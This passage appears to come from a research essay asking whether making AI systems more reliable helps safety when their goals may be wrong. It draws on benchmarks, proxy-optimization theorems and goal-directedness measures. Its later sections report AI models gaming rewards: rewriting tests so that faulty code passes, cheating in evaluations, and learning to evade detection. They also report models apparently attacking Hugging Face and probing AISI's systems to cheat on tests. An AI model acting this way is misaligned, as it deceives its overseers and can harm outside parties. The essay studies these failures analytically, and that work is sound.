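On this scale a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the most serious as 1, so the worst violation weighs only four times as much as the mildest. But the concern about misdirection is that it may be hundreds of times worse than a breakdown. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

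### Easy questions and repeated tries

AI has recently contributed to computer-checked proofs in advanced mathematics, but leading models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in sets of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one correctly can also answer the others.

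Researchers tested 18 models from leading companies. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the stricter measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

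Small error rates can compound into a drop of roughly this size. A model that was right 97% of the time, with each try independent, would be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. This matters for any job with many steps, because a single error can spoil the whole job.

Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores are not typical of easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting mugs is a capability failure, and fixing it is about as clear a gain as reliability research can offer. The results strengthen the case that the best models still break down, but the study did not test what happens when an agent with a wrong goal becomes more reliable.

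### Accuracy and robustness in rules

Lawmakers and standards bodies have also made reliability a condition of safe use. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lives. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and medical care. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The Act originally applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

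The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in 2023. The framework lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as a necessary basis for the others, such as safety and fairness. A system is valid if there is evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not to change the material on reliability.

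Both documents tie good performance to a system's intended purpose, so a system that skilfully pursued a different purpose would fall short, provided that someone tested it where the two purposes call for different behaviour. Neither provision distinguishes this failure from a breakdown, so a provider could improve its results by reducing breakdowns alone. However, NIST's account of robustness adds that a system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. For a system whose goal may be wrong, that could mean stopping instead of carrying on competently.

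### How much these authors claim

None of these authors claims that greater reliability helps without exception. Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest when they say that adding nines always has high value, but they mean nines of protection against catastrophe. In the same paper, they write that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, and they ask safety researchers to check whether their work also increases general AI ability.

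Rabanser and colleagues reject the claim that reliability is always a gain. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. They also deny that higher scores are always better, though they give the harmless example of a brainstorming tool that would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

Raji and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think that for the systems people use now, failures to work deserve more attention than an AI that competently pursues a catastrophic goal. They know of that possibility but set it aside as premature or speculative. Humanity's First Exam scores answers to single questions, so it does not measure goal failures, and Article 15 and NIST's "valid and reliable" do not mention them. The view that reliability is always a gain is therefore easier to find as an assumption behind scores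 and rules than as a thesis that anyone defends. Some researchers would defend it by arguing that goal failure is just ordinary generalization failure.

### Errors and the catastrophic part of the risk

People who worry about goal failures can accept almost all of this evidence. They agree that errors do serious harm and that a more competent AI is less likely to crash a car, cause a nuclear meltdown or start a war by misunderstanding the strategic situation. They disagree about how much of the total danger comes from such errors. For example, Shah, Irpan and colleagues thought it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would cause severe harm.

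One reason is that people can often recover from errors. A state can clear someone it has falsely accused, though perhaps years too late, and a company can withdraw a product that does not work. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their risk equation to account for this by dividing the risk by people's ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They point out that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI.

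The other reason is that an AI too weak to overpower anyone poses no danger of doing so, whatever its goal. Making it more capable may prevent many ordinary accidents, but it cannot reduce a danger that the weaker system never posed. For this danger, the relevant measure is how safe an AI is once it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

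## Whether competence and goals can be separated

The warning about capability robustness applies only if a system's skills can improve while its goal stays wrong. People who count every gain in reliability as a gain in safety can reject this assumption by arguing that a goal failure is just another way of generalizing badly, so better generalization should reduce it along with every other failure.

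### The objection that goal failures are nothing new

In July 2020, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, raised this objection to the work on learned optimization that had led to Mikulik's two axes. That work gave the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so the agent may learn to seek red things rather than doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to the red objects.

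The contributor pointed out that a plain image classifier, which does no planning, would fail in the same way. If all its examples of doors were red, it might learn to detect red instead of doors. It would still detect red perfectly after the doors turned blue, so its skill would carry over but be applied to the wrong target. The contributor agreed that this was bad but thought it was a textbook failure that needed no new name.

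Most of the replies accepted that goal failures are a kind of generalization failure. One respondent considered them more worrying for safety than other generalization failures, and thought systems that internally search for ways to achieve a wrong objective were more worrying still. Another said that people working on "robustness" had not been distinguishing failures of capability from failures of objective, although the line between them is blurry. A third proposed judging such systems by their effect on the world, since a system that reliably steers events in an unintended direction does more damage than one that gives wrong answers, and a system that can search for plans is more likely to be able to steer events.

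The classifier example supports the assumption behind the warning, because greater skill makes even this ordinary failure worse. Suppose the classifier labels an object a door whenever it detects red, and it judges colour correctly with probability a. On a test set of blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it gives the right label only when it gets the colour wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − a. Improving its colour detection from 80% to 99% would reduce its accuracy at identifying doors from 20% to 1%.

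### What behaviour leaves open

In that example, the skill and the target are easy to tell apart because both are specified. With a real system, people have to work them out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior when nobody knows how rational it is. The paper focuses on humans, but its mathematics applies to any agent.

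They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy π, which gives the agent's action in every state. They explain the policy with a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the agent's skills and biases. A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is very short, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do. Other pairs fit as well. Let Rπ give a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent in fact takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Let g be a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and let −g be one that always picks the lowest. Then

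g(Rπ) = π

−g(−Rπ) = π.

The first line describes an agent that competently gets what it wants. The second describes an agent that wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. The two agents act identically in every state, so we cannot tell them apart by observing them further. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin might be heading skilfully for the end of the level, which would be a goal failure, or it might want the coin and plan so badly that it always misses it, which would be a capability failure.

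The second explanation seems absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation may not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. They argue that the absurd pairs are among the simplest because they need little code beyond a description of the policy itself, while a realistic account of a person's desires and biases needs more. This part of their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a condition that nobody has defined precisely. They conclude that choosing a sensible pair requires "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

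Assuming that an agent is competent does not remove all uncertainty about what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients and always picks the one it expects to work better. It then treats patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit everything the AI did and saw in training. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%; in the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Observers cannot know which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

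The AI's goal is the same in both models. If it chose the worse treatment, an observer might mistake a wrong belief for a wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular choices, which is more likely when the new condition was common in training.

### Evidence from retraining and design

In the comments on Mikulik's post, a reader asked why anyone should prefer two axes to one if behaviour has no unique division into planning and reward. Another commenter replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that the division needs additional assumptions, and that people have such information all the time. Researchers can often guess which kind of failure they are seeing by retraining the system a little or changing its prompt. Shah, Varma and colleagues build the same sort of test into their definition of goal misgeneralization.

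Sometimes a system's goal can also be identified from its design. The commenter gave the example of a robot that plans by searching for movements that score well on a reward function its engineers wrote by hand. In new surroundings, the robot may perform badly because the search is too hard. A sceptic could infer some other reward function that the clumsy movements maximize and call this an alignment failure, but the commenter thought that would be going too far.

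Retraining is better evidence than observation because it shows how the system responds to a change. But this evidence depends on an ability that the agent picks up quickly having already been there, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed. The reply is persuasive for cases like CoinRun, where the missing ability is simple and the agent needs little retraining. It is weaker for a system that needs moderate retraining, since the ability might have been partly there.

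Another commenter, William_S, suggested a way to measure capability robustness separately from alignment:

1. Observe the system out of distribution and infer a reward function from its behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Train a new system on that reward function until it does as well as the original.
3. Count the training steps that the new system needed.

A high count would mean that the original had kept hard-to-learn skills. For the CoinRun agent, the first step might yield a reward for moving right, and the count would reflect how long a beginner takes to learn to run and jump past the obstacles. The aim was to rely less on human judgments of competence.

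Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to the first step, because inferring a reward requires an assumption about how well the system plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which wrong assumptions about planning led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better assumptions reduced them. If the method assumes competence, it may infer that an agent that keeps falling into lava is seeking lava. The step count would partly correct this, because a beginner learns to fall into lava almost at once, and the low count would mark the agent as unskilled. However, an intricate but pointless routine could take a long time to copy and so appear skilful. The count also depends on the learning algorithm, so it would be more useful for comparing agents than for rating a single agent. William_S proposed the idea without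 testing it.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have since developed formal measures of how far an agent's behaviour serves a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores an agent by how accurately one can predict its actions by assuming it pursues that goal. An agent that acts at random gets the lowest score, but a clumsy agent that is trying hard can also score poorly, so the measure mixes motivation with ability.

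Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability. Their score is

GD = (A − B)/(C − B),

where A is the agent's average result, B is the result of acting at random, and C is the result the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. For example, if random choices produce towers 15 cm high, full use of the agent's abilities would produce 17 cm, and the agent actually builds 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

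Everitt and colleagues estimated C by testing each ability separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. They also asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and used its errors to simulate the towers it could have built. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most fell short of what their abilities allowed.

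Goal-directedness and performance also differed. On a task that required planning and building two towers, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was the only task, but did no better than the others on the combined task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

These results show that researchers can distinguish some failures to use a skill from a lack of the skill. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that neglected the towers because it was pursuing another goal would score the same as a careless one, and the concern about misdirection applies only to the model pursuing another goal.

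Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. They also ask how finely to specify a goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. The CoinRun agent's goal raised the same problem. They accept that correcting for ability could in theory deal with cases like the empty maze, but it does not settle how finely to describe the goal. Their doubts matter less for the warning, because the agent leaves the coin behind whether its goal is "move right" or "reach the wall". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid naming a goal by separating errors that are consistent across repeated runs from errors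 that vary.

Researchers can also look inside a system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move step by step to a target square on a grid. They trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid. About 70% of the squares in the reconstructed maps were correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests the model was still trying to reach the target but had misjudged where things were.

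The results behind that average range from 88.4% on fairly open grids to 37.4% on maze-like grids. On open grids, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so an inaccurate map can make a bad move look sensible by chance. Altering the model's internal activity also did not reliably change its moves, so the probe may have picked up information the model was not using.

In another test, the researchers put a useless key on the grid. The model still reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A wrong map would not explain these moves, so the same agent can make some errors because its information is poor and others because it is drawn to something irrelevant.

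### Skill and alignment in working agents

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, scored skill and alignment separately for ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. They took 89 existing tasks and removed a necessary detail from each user's instructions. They put the detail in a place where the agent would probably find it, such as a file or a code comment, beside an unrelated instruction that the agent should ignore. They then measured how often the agent completed the task after seeing the detail, counting only tasks it could do with full instructions, and how often it ignored the distraction. The alignment score is the product of the two. Four of the agents show how much the results varied:

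| Model | Original tasks completed | Used the necessary detail | Ignored the distraction | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally capable, but one followed most of the distracting instructions and the other almost none. So capability does not determine how closely an agent keeps to its task. But this is a mild form of misdirection, because the distractions were harmless chores and agents that did them usually finished the user's task too. The study also compared different models rather than following one model as it became more capable.

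Other evidence shows that the two axes overlap. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to make it retry failed payments. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through, so an agent that simply follows the instruction will charge customers twice. The paper uses the term "outcome alignment" for the ability to work out and deliver what the user really needs.

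In one test, eight leading models attempted 64 software and research tasks whose instructions covered at most two of five requirements, leaving the agent to discover the rest by investigating. Success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. Most failures came from missing or misusing the available evidence, and fewer came from poor execution. Learning to read the payment records would make an agent more skilful and also bring its work closer to what its user wants, just as a single improvement to Christiano's system that predicts people's preferences would do both.

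In some tests, a judge decides which kind of failure occurred. *ConflictBench* (2026) presents AI systems with conflicts between human welfare and their own interests. When a system fails to protect people, the judge reads its written reasoning. The judge classifies the failure as one of values if the system hesitated because a rescue might lead to its own shutdown, and as one of capability if the system consistently put people first but could not find a way to save them. This is a practical way to divide the cases, but it works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour.

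### When a wrong goal looks like incompetence

Hadshar (2023) argues in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that wrong goals often come with capability failures in real settings, and that systems with badly wrong goals are therefore unlikely to be deployed. Hadshar's example is a system that learned from its training pictures that tumours photographed with a ruler are malignant. On more varied pictures, it fails to identify malignant tumours.

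Whether this is a capability failure depends on the task used to measure competence. The system is incompetent at diagnosing cancer but may be excellent at spotting rulers, just as the red-door classifier is excellent at spotting red. Hubinger defines capability robustness relative to the objective that the system's behaviour suggests, so the system would count as competent under that definition. Hadshar's practical point holds either way, since doctors would reject the system if they tested it on pictures without rulers. Such testing gives less protection against a wrong goal if the system performs well in every test people think to run.

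The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* takes the opposite view of such cases. It describes a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child wearing a hat because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats. The drone aims well, so better aim would not help. The essay says the same of chatbots that flatter users or make up facts, and of coding agents that rewrite a test so that their faulty program passes. These systems are able to disagree with the user, admit uncertainty or leave the test alone, but training rewarded them for something else. In the terms used here, many of these cases involve reward misspecification, because the reward itself favoured flattery or guessing.

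A reader of the essay objected that on this account any departure from ideal behaviour, including an ordinary software bug, could count as misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the term in general. If people treat every harmful or unintended outcome as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that they cannot test independently. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The essay acknowledges that a coding agent may sincerely try to help without understanding that the user wants to keep certain files, which is at least partly a failure of ability.

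The diagnosis affects which research looks dangerous. For example, the work on hallucination that Jha and colleagues discuss can improve either competence or goals. If a model makes up an answer because it lacks the facts, teaching it the facts increases its competence. If it can already tell that it is unsure but has learned to guess, teaching it to admit uncertainty mainly corrects its goal.

### How much separation the warning needs

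The warning would need a clean division between skills and goals only if it claimed that they never affect each other. It needs a weaker condition, that goals can improve more slowly than skills, and the numerical illustration can show how much more slowly. There, q (the chance that a competent system's goal is wrong) stayed at 5% while r (the chance that the system stays competent) rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose instead that the work that raises r also lowers q, according to

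q = 0.05 × (0.5/r)ᵏ.

The number k, also invented for illustration, measures how closely skills and goals are linked. If k = 0, better skills do not improve the goal. If k = 1, q is inversely proportional to r, so the overall chance of misdirection, rq, stays at 2.5%. For any k below 1, misdirection becomes more frequent as skills improve. If misdirection is a hundred times as harmful as a breakdown, the rise in r lowers the system's expected value when k is below about 0.53, so better skills could do harm even if goals improved considerably with them.

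Testers can look for this pattern without determining a system's goals. In CoinRun, they could count the levels in which the agent dies and those in which it reaches the end without the coin, then count again after further training. If deaths fell and missed coins rose, the training would have replaced breakdowns with misdirected behavior, whichever planner and reward function best explained the agent. For systems with less obvious failures, testers would first have to know which competent-looking outcomes to count as misdirected.

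## Whether competence makes a wrong goal more harmful

The warning about capability robustness holds only if a sufficiently skilled agent does more harm by competently pursuing a wrong goal than by breaking down. Langosco and colleagues base their claim that an agent competently pursuing a wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states" on a theorem about agents whose designers give them an incomplete goal.

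### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The world has L attributes that the person values, and the person's utility U rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that includes only J of the attributes (J < L). The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

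Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which stands for limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement, and raises both equally by taking equal amounts from diversity and well-being:

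| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises until the four attributes are equal, then falls, and ends below its starting point.

The final loss is small because no attribute in this table can go below zero. The theorem concerns worlds where things can get much worse. For any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy will end at or below that level if two conditions hold:

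- Moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all possible states with utility of at least u. Slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits frees some resources, and using them to increase an attribute in the proxy raises the score further. So the state with the highest proxy score overall has utility below u. The argument works for any choice of attributes, as long as the proxy omits at least one, and for any method of optimization.

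A world with two attributes shows how much depends on the second condition. Let the proxy count x and omit y, let U = x + y, and let resources require

y ≤ 10 − x²/4.

If the agent starts at x = 0 and uses up y to raise x, utility changes by x − x²/4. At x = 2 the person has gained 1, the maximum possible. At x = 4 the gain is gone, and the person has lost 15 at x = 10 and 80 at x = 20. But if y cannot fall below zero, the agent has to stop at about x = 6.3, where the loss is only 3.7.

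A NeurIPS referee restated the theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) more plainly, writing that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if part of the space it can reach is arbitrarily bad. The theorem does not show that a given system can reach such states, which depends on what the system has access to. A concern in the review summary was how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot can keep every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the other attributes as the person does, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

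### When the proxy is close to the intended goal

In the table, the system's early work is entirely beneficial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this for a robot that does not waste resources. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from it per unit of resource. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small gains in the proxy also raise true utility. The recommendation system starts with little revenue and engagement, so adding to them is worth more than what it takes from the other attributes. The guarantee no longer holds once the four attributes are equal. People must then change the proxy or stop the robot, so the robot must work slowly enough for them to react and must not prevent them from intervening.

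Agents with little experience or computing power may even need a proxy. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which such agents often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. For example, an animal that seeks food may leave more descendants than one that tries to work out how each action affects its number of descendants.

In the expected-value model, the cost of misdirection, m, was a fixed number. In the world of x and y it depends on how far the agent takes its goal:

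m = x²/4 − x.

The table below uses this formula with b (the benefit of success) and c (the loss from a breakdown) both set to 1. The benefit is 1 because the best outcome available in this world is worth 1.

| How far the agent raises x | Cost of misdirection (m) | Reliability does harm when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 (a benefit) | never |
| 4 | 0 | never |
| 10 | 15 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 80 | 2.5% |

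Better capability robustness therefore makes the agent's skills hold up more often, which raises r, and may also let the agent pursue its goal further, which raises x. Suppose q, the chance of a wrong goal, is 5%, and r rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent always stops at x = 4, expected value rises from about zero to 0.76. If the same improvement also takes the agent from x = 4 to x = 20, expected value falls to −2.8. A developer who observed the agent only at x = 2 would conclude that its goal was fine.

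It is hard to tell from the rewards alone how closely a proxy must match the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* describes an agent that earns a large reward, M, for reaching a final goal, but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere. Suppose the proxy also gives M/20 per step for staying in a state that is useful only as a step toward the goal. If each trip to the goal took 100 steps, it would earn about M/100 per step. Staying in the intermediate state would earn five times as much, so an agent that maximized the proxy would never go on to the goal. A less capable agent might sometimes reach it by accident. Staying in the intermediate state resembles the mistake of the agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed, and here a small error in the reward is enough to cause it.

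### Better agents with faulty rewards

Langosco and colleagues also cite experiments by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) as evidence that agents with imperfect proxies may fail suddenly as they become more capable. Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the agents' ability by changing how large their networks were, how finely they could choose actions, how noisy their observations were and how long they trained. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the weaker ones.

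In one traffic task, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true aim is short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all cars. Agents with small networks merged, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived.

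Past a certain level of ability, the agents abruptly switched to a different strategy and the true reward fell sharply. In the example with x and y, utility falls along a smooth curve, so people who kept measuring it would see the decline begin. But when an agent discovers a new strategy, a harmless proxy can suddenly become harmful, and tests of slightly weaker agents would give little warning. In response, Pan and colleagues proposed that researchers develop detectors for unusual behaviour.

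### Whether more capable language models cheat more often

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Language models do this when, for instance, they alter the tests that check their code. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

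Some of the evidence that more capable models cheat more comes from coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for existing tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told eight models to follow the instructions. Any model that passed had cheated. More capable models generally cheated more on tasks involving several files. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set and 54% in another. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

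Small changes in the setting greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating. On a set of single-file problems, stricter instructions cut the rate from 92% to 1%. On the set where it had cheated 54% of the time, letting it hand an impossible task back to a person cut the rate to 9%.

On tasks that models can complete honestly, greater ability often goes with less cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models both scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker models' scores dropped much more on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues think stronger models are better at working out what the visible tests are meant to check. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests.

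Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o succeeded at 79.5% and used one in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in either direction. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system without leaving the permitted area. Every model sometimes broke the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times and detected cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, the differences between these three could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated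 in 9.1% of runs, and The Decoder gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate. AISI suggests that how developers train a model, including its alignment training, strongly affects how often it cheats.

Developers' own reports also give mixed evidence. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates for tasks in which models used a computer's graphical interface and were told not to hack. The rate was 3.8% for Mythos Preview, 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, quoted in R&D World, acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

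METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lower figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, so the model caught cheating most was not the most capable.

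### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks are for each model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in three language models that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern strengthened over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening the pattern moderately reduced cheating in one model, Qwen, but the pattern's relationship to cheating differed between models.

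If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, a stronger model will cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it gets stuck less often, even if its goal has not improved. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld raise this possibility in *EvilGenie* (2025), where reward hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable. They could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks. Rogero reports that some models that behaved well on Thaman's standard tasks cheated on harder versions. People also tend to give better models harder work, so a fall in cheating on old tests may not carry over to real use.

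Training is another confounding factor. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 belong to the same family, but R1-Zero received additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero's exploit rate of 13.9% with V3's 0.6%, and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes an experiment that varied model size and reward quality. Larger models hacked less, but even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward, hacked at a rate of 11.9%. When the reward checked only outcomes, training remained harmful on average at every model size.

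These results count against a simple rule that more capable models cheat more often. They support the weaker conclusion that capability alone does not remove the tendency to cheat, and that a poor reward can still do damage in a large model.

### How much damage each exploit does

How often a model cheats is mainly evidence about q, the chance that it competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' claim is about m, the harm when it does. AISI makes this distinction when it warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because they may find exploits that are harder to detect and more damaging.

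Individual cases fit this warning. One of Rogero's early examples of reward hacking is a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing a race, and this hurt nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had assigned them. A boat in a simple game could not have done this, whatever its goal. AISI describes a less serious case, in which a mistake in the set-up made a task impossible and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Good security prevented any damage.

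These incidents show that greater skill widens the range of harm, but they don't establish how m grows on average, because evaluators publish rates far more often than measures of damage. Access also grew with skill, since the boat could not reach the internet and the later models could.

Greater capability may also make a fault harder to remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines what happens when models with known faults are trained to give more consistent outputs. This training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It did so in none of the runs at 70 billion parameters, where reward hacking rose by 23% on average. The researchers suggest that larger models carry out their exploits more coherently, but the study included only ten runs for each fault at that size.

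Detection also affects m, because people can limit the damage from an exploit they notice early. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassured METR because it was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. m could therefore rise while the rate of detected cheating falls.

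### From faulty rewards to learned goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and Pan and colleagues' experiments concern reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues apply these results to learned proxies without proving that the conditions still hold.

The theorem does not depend on where the proxy came from. It applies to a learned goal if the agent keeps pushing that goal towards its maximum, the goal omits something people value, and pursuing it uses up resources that the omitted thing needs. The CoinRun agent's goal does not meet these conditions, because the agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches the end of the level, and people lose only the coin when it runs there. A goal such as raising a company's revenue would be much more likely to meet them, because there is always more revenue to seek and almost any resource can help.

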